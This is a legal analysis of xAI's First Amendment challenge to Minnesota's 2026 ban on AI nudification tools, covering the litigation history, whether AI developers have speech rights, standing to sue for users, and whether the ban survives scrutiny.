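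By the time of the hearing, Minnesota had also asked Frank to dismiss the case. According to MLex's *xAI can't sue Minnesota over nude deepfake ban on behalf of users* (2026), the state argued that xAI has no speech of its own at stake and cannot assert its users' rights. Mealey's *U.S. Expresses Interest In x.AI’s Nudification Suit; Minnesota Moves To Dismiss* (2026) reports that the federal government filed a statement comparing the ban with federal laws against the same kind of harm.

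Frank refused the preliminary injunction on September 4. He found no irreparable harm, again partly because of the delay. He also found that the balance of harms and the public interest tipped "steeply in favor of the State" (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban*, 2026). He called the constitutional issues "complex" and said he would address them soon, when he ruled on the motion to dismiss.

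xAI appealed the same day. Frank then refused to suspend the law during the appeal, as Miller reported in *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI ‘nudify’ law during appeal* (2026), so the company asked the Eighth Circuit to do it.

### Why *Kohls v. Ellison* mattered

Frank's emphasis on delay came from a dispute over another Minnesota law, which bans certain deepfakes intended to influence elections. Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies, had posted an AI-generated video of Kamala Harris and labelled it as parody. Musk shared it on X without saying so, and Mary Franson, a Minnesota legislator, shared Musk's post. Kohls and Franson challenged the law and asked for a preliminary injunction.

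A trial judge refused to issue a preliminary injunction against Minnesota's election deepfake law in January 2025, and the Eighth Circuit upheld the refusal in *Kohls v. Ellison* on February 9, 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026), a legal blog post, reproduces much of the opinion. Chief Judge Steven Colloton wrote that Kohls could not sue, because a labelled parody is not realistic enough to count as a deepfake under the law. Franson, who had voted for the law, could sue, but she had waited 16 months without a good explanation. The court upheld the refusal because of that delay and did not decide whether the law was constitutional.

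In July, Frank cited the trial judge's ruling in *Kohls* for the point that a challenger can sue on the day a law is enacted. The state cited the appeals decision to argue that a free-speech claim does not by itself prove irreparable harm. It also cited *Maixner v. Eidsness* (2026), in which the Eighth Circuit reversed an injunction because the trial judge had presumed such harm in a First Amendment case.

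*Kohls* supports Frank's ruling but did not require it. The Eighth Circuit held only that the trial judge had not abused her discretion, so another judge could excuse a similar delay. xAI also waited much less time, suing 81 days after the governor signed the law and before the state could enforce it, whereas the law Franson challenged was already in force. The state's best reply is that other companies moved faster. On May 26, the governor signed a ban on prediction markets that was also due to take effect on August 1. Challengers had filed three lawsuits by June 3, which gave the court time to rule in July.

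The state's argument that xAI risks only financial losses, which damages could repair, is weaker. States are generally immune from damages claims in federal court, so xAI probably could not recover those losses from Minnesota even if it won. In *Iowa Utilities Board v. FCC* (1996), the Eighth Circuit accepted that the threat of unrecoverable economic loss can be irreparable harm.

The *Kohls* decision could also affect what the nudification ban covers. Both laws apply only to images realistic enough that a reasonable person would believe them. If a parody label exempts a video from the election law, a prominent "AI-generated" label may exempt a nude from the nudification ban, because a viewer who reads it has no reason to think the body is real. A toolmaker might then try to comply by labelling every picture. The labels would do little for victims if users could crop them out, and a court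 might well judge a picture as it would look without its label.

### What xAI changed in Grok

xAI altered Grok's image tools for Minnesota users before Frank ruled on the preliminary injunction. Ticong (2026), in *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok*, reports that the company said it had disabled nudification in the state and added location controls. It also reported that moderation of image-editing requests from Minnesota users had risen by more than 10 percent.

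The changes weaken xAI's request for an injunction, because a company that has disabled the feature is less likely to face fines soon. They also support the state's claim that compliance is technically feasible. But xAI can point to the extra moderation as evidence that the law is already restricting speech. The 10 percent figure alone is not enough to establish this, because it does not separate lawful edits from attempts to undress people. A sample of the blocked requests would be much more useful to a court.

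xAI's own rules already prohibited nudifying real people, so it is fair to ask what was left to disable. One possibility is that its safeguards were letting prohibited pictures through. Another is that Minnesota's definition, with its inner thighs and male chests, covers many pictures that xAI does not regard as nudification. Both may be true.

### The October order and what remains undecided

On October 2, the Eighth Circuit granted xAI an injunction. The one-sentence order gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026), which relays a CBS Minnesota report. MPR News reported that xAI had disputed the finding that it delayed, and had said in its appeal that Grok has "rigorous protections" against sexualized images of real people.

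Courts usually consider a challenger's chance of success before they suspend a law during an appeal, so the order is a good sign for xAI, but it is not a ruling that the law is unconstitutional. The judges may simply have thought three months was not too long to wait.

It is also unclear whom the order protects. News reports describe the whole law as on hold, but xAI had asked Frank to stop enforcement only against xAI, and the attorney general is the only defendant. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal courts probably cannot grant an injunction broader than necessary to protect the parties who sued. Unless the Eighth Circuit went beyond xAI's original request, other toolmakers may still face enforcement, and victims may still be able to bring private suits.

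As of the October order, no court had decided:

- whether the ban violates the First Amendment, either on its face or as applied to xAI
- whether strict or intermediate scrutiny applies
- whether xAI has speech rights of its own in Grok's image tool, or can assert those of its users
- whether "intimate part" includes a man's chest, whether a company "allows" what it tried to block, and how to count uses
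- whether Section 230 protects a toolmaker from this kind of claim

The Eighth Circuit could decide the appeal on delay and irreparable harm alone, as it did in *Kohls*, without answering any of these questions. The *Kohls* appeal took 13 months, and the trial court did nothing in the meantime because both sides had agreed to wait. If xAI's appeal takes as long, a decision would come in October 2027. Frank could rule on the constitutional questions sooner if he decides the motion to dismiss while the appeal is pending.

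## Whether an AI developer has speech rights in its image tool

Minnesota argued in its motion to dismiss that xAI has no speech rights of its own and cannot rely on its users' rights. If the courts agree, xAI will lose its First Amendment case before they consider how much lawful speech the ban restricts. AI Challenge Watch's page on the lawsuit, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, reports that both sides asked Judge Frank to delay the hearing on the motion to dismiss until he had ruled on the preliminary injunction. Kosseff (2026), in *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment*, writes that the dispute may soon clarify some of the limits on regulating AI. It can do that only if the courts let xAI raise the First Amendment issue.

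xAI's position combines a claim that users speak through the pictures they make, a claim that xAI itself speaks through Grok's output, and a claim that xAI supplies a means of speech that the state may not single out. The claim about users is strong and the claim about xAI's own speech is weak. The claim about the means of speech is better than Minnesota admits, but it mostly comes down to whether a company may sue on its customers' behalf.

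### Users who speak through pictures

In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), video game companies challenged a California law against selling or renting violent games to minors. The Supreme Court struck it down, and Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that it "makes no difference" whether a law regulates creating, distributing or consuming speech. xAI cites *Brown* to argue that making a picture counts as speech even before anyone shares it.

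The Eighth Circuit has taken a similar but narrower view of photography. In *Ness v. City of Bloomington* (2021), a Minnesota city had banned photographing children in its parks without a parent's consent. Sally Ness wanted to film a park to document a dispute over how a mosque and a school used it. The court ruled for her, reasoning that taking a picture is speech if it is a step towards later speech. This reasoning fits a satirist who plans to post an AI-made picture well, but a man who makes nudes of his colleagues and means to keep them to himself would have to rely on *Brown* instead.

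The Minnesota Attorney General largely concedes that users have speech rights here, writing that xAI has no First Amendment interest at stake but "its users do". The state tries to narrow that interest by arguing that nudity is not inherently expressive, citing cases in which the Supreme Court let governments require nude dancers to wear some clothing. But those cases involved people who were naked in public. A picture is a medium of expression whatever it shows, and *Jenkins v. Georgia* protected a film that contained nudity.

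The state's lawyers also point out that the software does nearly all the work. Copyright law partly supports them, since the U.S. Copyright Office concluded in 2025 that someone who only types a prompt usually has too little control over the result to be its author. But people can speak without being authors. Someone who forwards a cartoon is speaking, and a photograph taken with an automatic camera is still speech.

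### xAI as the speaker

xAI relies on *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023) to argue that it speaks through Grok. Lorie Smith, a Colorado web designer, feared that state law would force her to make wedding websites for same-sex couples. The Supreme Court ruled for her, six to three. It treated the websites as her speech even though each would tell a couple's story and her speech might combine with theirs. By analogy, xAI could be speaking when its model turns a user's request into a picture.

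The analogy is not close. Smith intended to vet each project and produce original work for it, and Colorado had agreed that the websites would be expressive. Nobody at xAI sees a picture before Grok delivers it. Smith also objected to conveying a message she disagreed with, whereas xAI says its own rules already forbid nudifying real people. The Minnesota Attorney General also uses xAI's complaint against it, because in it the company calls Grok Imagine, its image generator, a "tool" and a "product", and describes the output as "images and videos that users create".

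xAI could do better by relying on editorial choice. In *Moody v. NetChoice*, the Supreme Court said that a platform engages in expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts according to its own standards. xAI arguably does something similar when it decides what Grok will refuse to draw. But if xAI's rules and Minnesota's ban forbid the same picture, the ban overrides no choice of xAI's. The argument would help only with pictures that xAI wants to allow and Minnesota does not, such as a realistic image of a shirtless politician. Justice Amy Coney Barrett also wondered, in a separate opinion in *Moody*, whether a human being makes an expressive choice at all when a platform leaves the decision to an AI model.

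A company that claims its tool's images as its own speech will find it harder to invoke Section 230's protection for users' content.

Minnesota cites *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), in which a Florida mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a chatbot. Character Technologies asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds. She refused, saying she was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The case later settled, according to TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026), so she never made a final ruling on the question.

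*Garcia* gives Minnesota only limited support. Judge Conway treated the app as a product, but only for claims that arose from defects in the app and not from the ideas or expression in it. She also let the company assert its users' right to receive the chatbot's words, while Minnesota says xAI cannot assert its own users' rights in the same way.

### The scholarly dispute

In *Speech Certainty* (*Stanford Law Review*, 2025), Mackenzie Austin and Max Levy make the strongest recent argument against developers' speech rights. They argue that something is a person's speech only if that person knows what they are saying when they say it. The author of conventional software can work out in advance what it will print, but the developer of a machine-learning model can't, so they conclude that the model's output is not the developer's speech. On this test, a picture generated by Grok is not the speech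 of xAI's engineers, because they do not know what Grok will draw for its next user.

One objection to the test is that artists sometimes leave a work partly to chance, and a composer who chooses notes by coin toss is surely still expressing something. The test is more convincing when applied to a service that fills millions of requests no employee has read. It also allows for users to have speech rights, since a user who looks at a picture before posting it knows what it shows.

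TechFreedom, a think tank, bases its case for First Amendment protection on the public's interests. It warns that a government with power over what AI produces could distort people's understanding of the past and present. This argument does not depend on anyone at the company being a speaker. It has support in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), where the Supreme Court struck down a law that made the post office hold communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee asked for it. The Court relied on the rights of the American recipients, not those of the foreign senders.

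Both positions can be right, because users may have a right to make or receive a picture even if it is not xAI's speech. The argument based on users' rights is easiest to accept when someone asks a chatbot about history. It is harder to accept for a fabricated nude, which gives the user no true information about the person shown, though the user's right could still cover political satire or a transgender adult's picture of a future body.

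### A tax on ink and paper

xAI does not have to be a speaker if the Constitution also protects the means of speech. *Minneapolis Star & Tribune Co. v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983) arose from a Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that publications used. The state exempted the first $100,000 worth each year, so only 11 publishers owed anything in 1974, and one newspaper company paid about two thirds of the total. The Supreme Court struck down the tax because it singled out the press and, within the press, a few large papers. The company did not have to prove that legislators meant to censor it.

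The Minnesota Attorney General replies that the newspaper was itself a speaker, while xAI is more like the company that sold the ink. The parties were also speakers in two other cases that xAI cites, *Murdock v. Pennsylvania* (1943), about Jehovah's Witnesses who needed a licence to sell religious literature door to door, and *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), about money in election campaigns.

This distinction is fair, but it concerns who may challenge the law, not whether the law restricts speech. Suppose Minnesota had forbidden paper mills to supply any magazine that printed nudes. The magazines could have challenged that law, even though it penalised only the mills. A ban on an image tool can likewise restrict the speech of the people who make pictures with it, so the state needs some other reason why the First Amendment does not apply.

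### Function and content

The state's other reason is that the ban regulates what a product does. Its lawyers rely mainly on *Garcia* and three appeals court decisions about software and devices.

In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), film studios sued a hacker magazine for posting a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. They sued under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a federal law against breaking copy protection. The Second Circuit held that computer code is speech. But it applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld an order against posting the program because the order targeted the program's ability to unlock a disc, a "functional capability" that was not speech. *Corley* therefore helps Minnesota argue for intermediate rather than strict scrutiny, but it undermines the state's claim that a law about a tool raises no First Amendment issue.

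In *Green v. Department of Justice* (2024), a security researcher who wanted to publish a book on getting around security systems and an inventor who wanted to sell a device for editing copy-protected video challenged the same copyright law. The D.C. Circuit rejected their facial challenge. It compared selling such technology to selling lock picks for breaking into bookstores, which expresses nothing even if the buyer goes on to read a book.

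The newest decision, *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), concerned a New Jersey law that makes it a crime to distribute computer files for printing guns to people in the state who are not licensed or registered gun makers. The Minnesota Attorney General says the Third Circuit held that the code was not expressive. If that is accurate, *Defense Distributed* goes further than *Corley* and is the most helpful of the three decisions for the state.

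All three are poor matches for an image generator. The DVD program unlocked every film in the same way, whatever the film showed, and New Jersey's law covered files used to make weapons. Grok's output is a picture, and Minnesota's ban applies only if the picture shows one of the listed body parts. Grok may lawfully change the colour of a senator's shirt, for example, but arguably may not remove the shirt. The only way to tell whether the tool has performed the forbidden function is to look at what the picture depicts.

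*AI Speech Is Protected but Not Immune from Liability*, an article from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, makes the same criticism of the plaintiff's theory in *Garcia*. The plaintiff blamed faulty design, but the article considers the claim content-based because the alleged harm came entirely from what the chatbot said. The Free Speech Center's *How Does the First Amendment Govern Liability for AI* similarly concludes that product-liability and negligence claims generally raise First Amendment questions when they target AI outputs.

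Minnesota also cites two trial-court rulings about social media. In one, a federal judge in California distinguished between content and a tool that lets users manipulate it, which seems to closely describe an image editor. In the other, a Minnesota judge let the state's lawsuit against TikTok proceed because it was about addictive features. An endlessly scrolling feed may harm a teenager whether it shows cooking or politics, so a court can judge the feed without judging the videos, but it can't judge a nudification feature without judging the images it produces.

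The state's best argument is that the law targets a method, because its exemption for skilled work leaves the picture itself legal. This will matter when a court decides how much speech the ban restricts, but the First Amendment still applies. A law banning printing presses that can print nudes would regulate speech even if artists could still paint nudes.

### Suing for someone else's rights

Federal courts normally allow parties to assert only their own rights. Under *Powers v. Ohio* (1991), a party may assert another person's rights if the party has itself been injured, has a close relationship with that person, and can show that something hinders that person from suing. The Minnesota Attorney General argues that nothing prevents Grok's users from suing and that xAI lacks the required close relationship with them because its interests conflict with theirs.

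The overbreadth doctrine relaxes these requirements. The leading case is *Secretary of State of Maryland v. Joseph H. Munson Co.* (1984). Maryland barred charities from spending more than 25 percent of the money they raised on fundraising costs. Munson, a commercial fundraiser, regularly charged more than that. The law threatened Munson's business, but the speech at stake was the charities' appeals for money. The Supreme Court let Munson sue on the charities' behalf and struck down the limit.

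Courts in Minnesota have drawn two conditions from *Munson*. The speech a company wants to protect must be central to its own injury, and its interests must be consistent with those of the speakers. The company in *Munson* easily met both because it and its clients wanted to sign the same contracts.

Minnesota says xAI meets neither condition. The company bans users who attempt nudification and has sued some of them, which makes it an odd party to defend their right to make these images. SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed other people's misuse of its AI as a business risk in its filing to go public.

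However, an overbreadth challenge concerns lawful speakers, not the users xAI has sued. Someone who edits a photograph of their family, or even of a politician, has little in common with someone who makes a fake nude image of a classmate.

| User | Does the ban cover the picture? | Does xAI share the user's interest? |
|---|---|---|
| A student who nudifies a classmate | Yes | No; xAI forbids this, and the student has little or no lawful speech to defend |
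| An adult who nudifies a picture of herself | Yes | Only if xAI would allow it |
| A satirist who makes a realistic picture of a shirtless politician | Yes, according to xAI; no, according to the state, which says the ban exempts parody | Yes, if xAI's rules allow the picture |
| Someone who restores a family photograph | No, unless the result shows a newly exposed intimate part | Yes, if fear of penalties leads xAI to block harmless edits |

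The adult who nudifies herself is the difficult case for xAI. The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota's nudify ban* reports that the company's lawyer, Robert Dunn, told Judge Frank in August: "The state would punish xAI for allowing a user to nudify themselves." The article says xAI's policy forbids nude images of real people without their consent. But the state quotes a sworn company declaration describing a rule against "nudifying real persons", with no mention of consent. If xAI also refuses consensual requests, it is defending a use it does not offer. A judge should ask the company which rule it applies.

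xAI has a much better claim to represent the satirist. It wants to provide the picture and the user wants to make it, just as Munson and the charities wanted the same contracts. People who make harmless edits are also natural allies, since neither they nor xAI want a filter that blocks too much. However, the ban does not forbid their pictures, so xAI would need evidence that the threat of penalties is causing those refusals.

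### How other courts treat companies that sue for users

A June 2026 decision shows how a company could fail when it tries to assert its users' rights. NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, challenged an Ohio law requiring children under 16 to get a parent's consent before using social media. The trial court let NetChoice assert the children's rights and blocked the law, but a divided Sixth Circuit reversed. Judge Eric Clay wrote that NetChoice was not the appropriate party to litigate those rights, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sixth Circuit Revives Ohio's Social Media Limits for Minors* (2026). The legal blog internetcases explains that the companies' commercial interest in keeping minors engaged was in tension with the minors' own interests.

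Minnesota can use the ruling to show that courts look closely at whether a company and its users have the same interests. But the Ohio case involved children, whom the state was trying to protect from the companies, while an adult satirist does not need protection from Grok. The Fifth Circuit also reached the opposite result, letting NetChoice raise users' rights against a Mississippi law on social media.

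The Eighth Circuit's view matters most, and it faced a similar question in *NetChoice v. Griffin*, a case about an Arkansas age-verification law. Arkansas argued that trade associations like NetChoice cannot assert the rights of their members or their members' users. TechNet, another trade association, filed a brief opposing that argument. Even a ruling for Arkansas might not defeat xAI, because a trade association is a step further from users than the company that serves them.

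Supreme Court precedent on sellers is more favourable to xAI. In *Virginia v. American Booksellers Association* (1988), booksellers challenged a law against displaying sexual material where minors could look through it, and the Court let them assert the rights of book buyers. In *Kowalski v. Tesmer* (2004), the Court refused to let two lawyers sue on behalf of clients they did not yet have, but said it had been more willing to allow such suits in free-speech cases and where enforcing a law against one party would indirectly violate other people's rights. Unlike those lawyers, xAI already has the users whose rights it would assert, and fining it for a user's lawful satirical picture would indirectly violate that user's rights.

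xAI should therefore be able to assert the rights of at least some lawful users, though probably not those of users whose pictures it forbids. It could avoid most of the dispute by finding a satirist or another affected user to join the lawsuit. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), a group of the app's users brought their own challenge alongside the company's. For the same reason, a legislature should not expect rules about who may sue to protect a broad ban for long. If a court dismissed xAI's case on that ground, a user who wanted to make a lawful picture could bring the next one.

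## Whether the Minnesota ban restricts more speech than it needs to

If the courts let xAI assert its users' rights, they will have to decide whether Minnesota's ban restricts too much lawful speech. Strict scrutiny is probably the right test, and the ban would probably fail it, mainly because it covers pictures that show no nudity and makes companies liable without fault. But xAI could still lose, because it is challenging the whole law and has offered almost no evidence of how much lawful speech the ban affects.

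### Content or technique

*Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015) concerned an Arizona town that set stricter limits on signs directing people to events, such as church services, than on political signs. The Supreme Court held that a law that draws lines by subject matter must satisfy strict scrutiny, even if the legislature's motive was innocent. xAI argues that Minnesota's ban is such a law, because nobody can tell whether Grok has violated it without looking at what the picture shows.

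A law is not content-based merely because officials must examine speech to apply it. Austin, Texas, treated billboards differently depending on whether they advertised something on the same site, and an official had to read a billboard to find out. In *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising* (2022), the Supreme Court still considered the rule content-neutral, because the message mattered only for showing where the advertised thing was. The Minnesota Attorney General relies on this case to argue that a law can require officials to examine a picture and still be content-neutral.

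But Austin's rule treated a bakery and a law firm the same. Minnesota's ban applies if Grok adds a realistic breast or inner thigh to a real person's photograph, but not if it adds a beard. An official enforcing the ban has to look for a particular subject, which was the issue in *Reed*.

The state also argues that a law's purpose decides whether it is neutral. It quotes *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989), where the Court called the government's purpose "the controlling consideration". It also cites *SOB v. County of Benton* (2003), where the Eighth Circuit upheld a county's ban on live nude dancing because the aim was to combat side effects such as crime. On this view, Minnesota's ban is neutral because its purpose is to fight abuse, and the nudity is incidental.

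*Ward* does not help the state, because it concerned a rule on concert volume in Central Park that was neutral on its face. Under *Reed*, a good purpose does not make a law neutral if its text is not. The nude-dancing cases do not help either, because they concern secondary effects around a club, such as crime in the neighbourhood. The Court said in *R.A.V.* that people's reactions to speech are not secondary effects. A woman who finds a fake nude of herself is harmed by what the picture shows, so her harm is not a secondary effect either.

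Minnesota's lawyers add that the ban treats nudified images of politicians and pop stars alike. This shows the state is not taking sides in a debate, but under *Reed* a ban on a whole subject is content-based even if it applies to every point of view.

xAI therefore has the stronger argument for strict scrutiny. Winning this point might not save the ban anyway. The state cites *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014), in which the Court found that a Massachusetts law keeping people away from the entrances of abortion clinics was content-neutral. The Court then struck the law down under intermediate scrutiny, because Massachusetts had not seriously tried measures that would restrict less speech. Minnesota would face the same question about its ban.

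### Inner thighs and men's chests

xAI objects that the ban covers pictures with no nudity in them, such as those of men in swimwear. The state agrees that it does, but replies that the law is meant to stop software from exposing parts of the body that people did not choose to show in a particular picture.

Many of the women whose photographs Grok altered in January 2026 were shown in bikinis, and a legislature could reasonably want to protect them. But the Minnesota ban's definition covers far more, including a senator with his shirt off and a runner in short shorts. Reason's *Minnesota’s nudification ban could punish people over parodies and stripped-down selfies* (2026) points out that the ban even stops a service from showing users themselves in a bikini.

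In *Erznoznik v. City of Jacksonville* (1975), the Supreme Court struck down a Florida city's law for restricting too much speech in a similar way. The law barred drive-in cinemas from showing bare buttocks or breasts on screens visible from the street. It listed fewer body parts than Minnesota's ban does, but the Court noted that it would cover a film showing a baby's buttocks.

The state suggests that a court could read the definition more narrowly. Under *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), a federal court deciding a facial challenge must consider any limiting interpretation that a state court or enforcement agency has offered. But Minnesota's lawyers have interpreted the definition broadly for swimwear. Even if the state promised not to bring swimwear cases, companies would have little protection, because the people in the pictures can sue too.

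The Minnesota Supreme Court could still hold that software "depicts" an intimate part only if it shows the part uncovered. Most swimwear pictures would remain illegal even then, because the statute lists the inner thigh as an intimate part and nearly every swimsuit leaves it bare. To make those pictures legal, the court would also have to ignore the words "inner thigh" in the statute.

This objection is sound, and the legislature could have avoided the problem by keeping the shorter list in its own first draft.

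### News, medicine, art and satire

The ban has no exception for pictures with political, scientific, journalistic, artistic or medical value. The state responds that the realism condition already exempts parody and that people can make everything else with tools such as Photoshop.

The Minnesota Attorney General's brief gives two answers about a satirical picture of a male politician as a shirtless strongman. It first says that the picture is acceptable if its creator does not use an automatic tool, which implies that making it with Grok is illegal. It then says that the ban "fully exempts" parody, which would make it legal to create the picture with Grok.

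Limiting the ban to realistic images also doesn't protect uses that need a realistic image. Suppose a documentary maker wants to show how guards stripped and humiliated a named prisoner, and no photographs survive. A picture realistic enough to be useful would meet the ban's definition. A surgeon who wants to show a patient the likely result of an operation has the same problem.

The argument about Photoshop is better. A content-neutral law can restrict one way of speaking if it leaves good alternatives open, and the state says it has left every idea and every picture legal. But an alternative that costs much more or takes much longer may not be good enough. In *City of Ladue v. Gilleo* (1994), a Missouri suburb had banned most signs at homes, including Margaret Gilleo's sign against the Gulf War. The city said residents could hand out leaflets instead. The Court answered that a yard sign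 is unusually cheap and convenient, and that people of modest means may have no practical substitute. Someone who can't draw or afford an artist could say the same about an image generator, although the Court also relied on the law's special respect for the home.

Another difficulty is that the ban exempts tools that take skill to use, even though they can produce equally harmful pictures. Minnesota explains that automatic tools produce these pictures faster than any artist could. That is a good reason to regulate automatic tools first, but it does not explain why a news organisation may not use one.

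Mike Masnick, who runs the technology-policy site Techdirt, writes in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit* (2026) that the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld the state's revenge porn law in *Casillas* but made clear that it "went right up to the First Amendment line". He compares that law with the ban, which has none of its limits on intent and consent and exempts only skilled work.

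The state's weak answers about news, medical and artistic uses may matter less than they seem to, because those uses are probably rare and a court will not strike down a whole law over a handful of them. The lack of an exception for them is more damaging under strict scrutiny, because adding one would barely reduce victims' protection.

### Liability without fault

A company that tries hard to prevent nudification can still owe up to $500,000 for each picture its filter misses. If the company makes one cent of profit on each picture it edits, a single maximum penalty would wipe out the profit on 50 million pictures. It might reasonably respond by no longer editing photographs of people in Minnesota.

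The Supreme Court addressed this problem in *Smith v. California* (1959). Los Angeles had convicted a bookseller for keeping an obscene book in his shop, without having to prove that he knew what was in it. The Court reversed the conviction. It reasoned that a bookseller who is liable for books he has not read will stock only the ones he has read, so the public will lose access to lawful books. The First Amendment did not protect the obscene book, but the rule against it still needed a mental-state requirement so that booksellers would not stop stocking lawful ones.

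The Eighth Circuit has applied this principle broadly. In *Video Software Dealers Association v. Webster* (1992), it struck down a Missouri law against renting or selling certain violent videos to people under 17, partly because a dealer could break the law without knowing what a video contained. The court said that any law that chills protected speech must require knowledge. *Webster* binds Judge Frank, and it also binds Eighth Circuit panels unless the full court or the Supreme Court has overruled it.

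*Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) supports the same conclusion. Billy Counterman had sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met, and a jury convicted him because a reasonable person would have found them threatening. The Supreme Court held that the state had to prove at least recklessness, meaning that he consciously ignored a substantial risk that she would take the messages as threats. The First Amendment doesn't protect threats, but the Court wanted to avoid deterring lawful speech that resembles them.

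Minnesota's ban carries only civil penalties, whereas Counterman faced prison, but this difference gives the state only limited help. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the Court held that states may not impose liability for defamation without fault, even in a private person's civil lawsuit, though *Greenmoss* later left some doubt about whether that rule covers purely private speech. A penalty of $500,000 per picture is also heavier than many criminal fines.

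The state's lawyers reply that xAI has no excuse for ignorance and "cannot play the proverbial ostrich". The Minnesota Attorney General cites xAI's own complaint, which says the company suspended 50,000 accounts and sent more than 70,000 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in 2026, and that there were 244 arrests. These numbers would help prove that xAI knew about the abuse or recklessly ignored it, so they are a good argument for suing xAI under a law with a mental-state requirement. They are not a reason for Minnesota's law to lack one, and the ban also applies to small developers who have no such records.

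Minnesota could make a better argument by pointing out that a toolmaker can automatically check every picture before the user sees it, whereas a bookseller can't read every book. It therefore seems too generous to let a company escape liability just because no employee saw a particular picture. This argument supports requiring companies to use good safeguards and fix the ones that fail, but not penalizing them for every picture that gets past those safeguards.

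The state also compares nudification tools to drug paraphernalia, whose advertising governments may ban. But one of the cases it cites concerned objects "designed or intended for use" with drugs, so the seller's purpose mattered. A shop doesn't break such a law by selling a kitchen scale to someone who later weighs cocaine on it. A general image editor resembles that shop, while a dedicated nudification site resembles one that sells crack pipes.

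Because of *Webster*, this objection is the most likely to succeed in the Eighth Circuit. Kosseff wrote in November that the appeal may settle what state of mind AI companies must have to be liable. The state's best response would be to persuade the Minnesota Supreme Court that a company "allows" nudification only if it knows about it or fails to take reasonable precautions.

### Pictures that nobody shares

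xAI accepts that Minnesota has a legitimate interest in stopping people from spreading fake nudes, but says that a picture nobody shares is different. The state answers that the injury occurs as soon as the software makes the picture, whether or not the victim ever learns of it.

Laws against hidden cameras are a partial precedent, since they punish a man for secretly filming his tenant in the shower even if she never finds out. But he has seen her actual body without permission, whereas nudification software invents the body it shows. It is still an open question whether nudifying an adult's photograph causes a compelling harm before she knows about it.

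The objection that the ban restricts too much speech is weaker from a toolmaker than from a user. Someone who makes a fake nude with software on his own computer has shown it to nobody, but a company that makes one at his request has given a sexual picture of a woman to a man she did not choose. The company also cannot rely on the user's right to privacy at home. In *United States v. Reidel* (1971), the Supreme Court refused to extend *Stanley*, which lets people keep obscene material at home, to a man who sold such material by mail.

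The Minnesota Attorney General likewise treats delivery to the user as dissemination. That helps the state show harm, but it weakens the brief's other claim that xAI is not engaged in speech at all, because disseminating pictures is normally speech. A judge may well ask the state's lawyers to choose between the two positions.

Minnesota can also argue that nobody can reliably retrieve a picture once it exists, so the only safe time to act is before the software makes it. Under *Free Speech Coalition*, however, the government can't ban lawful speech merely because someone might later use it to commit a crime, which limits this argument. The state would do better to rely on the delivery itself. Of the five objections, this one helps xAI the least.

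### Narrower laws and the *Grokster* argument

xAI says that Minnesota could rely on less restrictive laws, such as its own law on sharing deepfakes and the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act. The state replies that these laws act too late, and compares them to putting out buckets in a flooding room without fixing the leak. Police also need a suspect they can identify and reach, and RAINN told legislators that more than half of victims do not know who targeted them.

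The state cites *MGM Studios v. Grokster* (2005) in support. Grokster and another company, StreamCast, gave away software that let people copy files directly from each other's computers. By one count in the case, nearly 90 percent of the files available were copyrighted. The Supreme Court said that when so many people misuse a product, suing each of them may be impossible, and the only practical option may be to sue the distributor. Nudification raises the same problem because it has millions of possible users and only a few large toolmakers.

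In *Grokster*, the Court held that a company is liable for its users' infringement if it distributes a product with the aim of promoting infringement, not merely because people misuse the product. It relied on evidence that both defendants had courted former users of Napster, an earlier file-sharing service known for piracy. It also said that if a product has substantial lawful uses, failing to install filters is not enough for liability without other evidence of intent. *Grokster* therefore supports a law against sites that advertise undressing women, but it gives little support for fining a general image editor that tried to stop nudification and sometimes failed.

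Minnesota also has to prove that the narrower laws do not work. In *United States v. Playboy Entertainment Group* (2000), Congress had required cable operators to scramble sexual channels completely or show them only late at night. A less restrictive law already let any household ask its operator to block a channel. Fewer than 0.5% of subscribers had asked, and the government argued that this showed the law did not work. The Court disagreed, because parents might not have known about the option.

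xAI can make a similar argument from the timing of the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Platforms had until May 19, 2026, to start handling removal requests, and Minnesota's governor signed the ban 12 days earlier, so the legislature could not have known how well the removal process would work. The state says that abuse continued while other laws were in force, but nearly every crime continues after it is outlawed, and this does not show that a ban is the only effective response.

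The state quotes *Playboy*'s statement that "targeted blocking" restricts less speech than banning, and says that its law is targeted because xAI can switch off nudification without switching off Grok. In *Playboy*, however, the phrase meant blocking a channel for households that requested the block, while other viewers could still watch it. Minnesota's ban removes the feature for everyone in the state.

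The state is right that laws on sharing cannot replace a law on toolmakers. But Minnesota could have limited its ban on toolmakers to nudity and added a mental-state requirement and an exception for verified consent. That narrower law would still stop most of the same abuse before the software makes the picture. The *Grokster* argument does not show why Minnesota needed to go further.

### How legal commentators judge the ban

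Riana Pfefferkorn told Indicator that the ban is "ridiculously unconstitutional". Masnick calls it "pretty clearly unconstitutional" and complains that it lets Musk pose as a martyr for free speech. He thinks a law aimed only at AI-made child sexual abuse material might have survived.

James Grimmelmann, who was more cautious before he sided with xAI, also pointed out to Indicator that the definitions cover images with scientific or political value and images that aren't really nudes.

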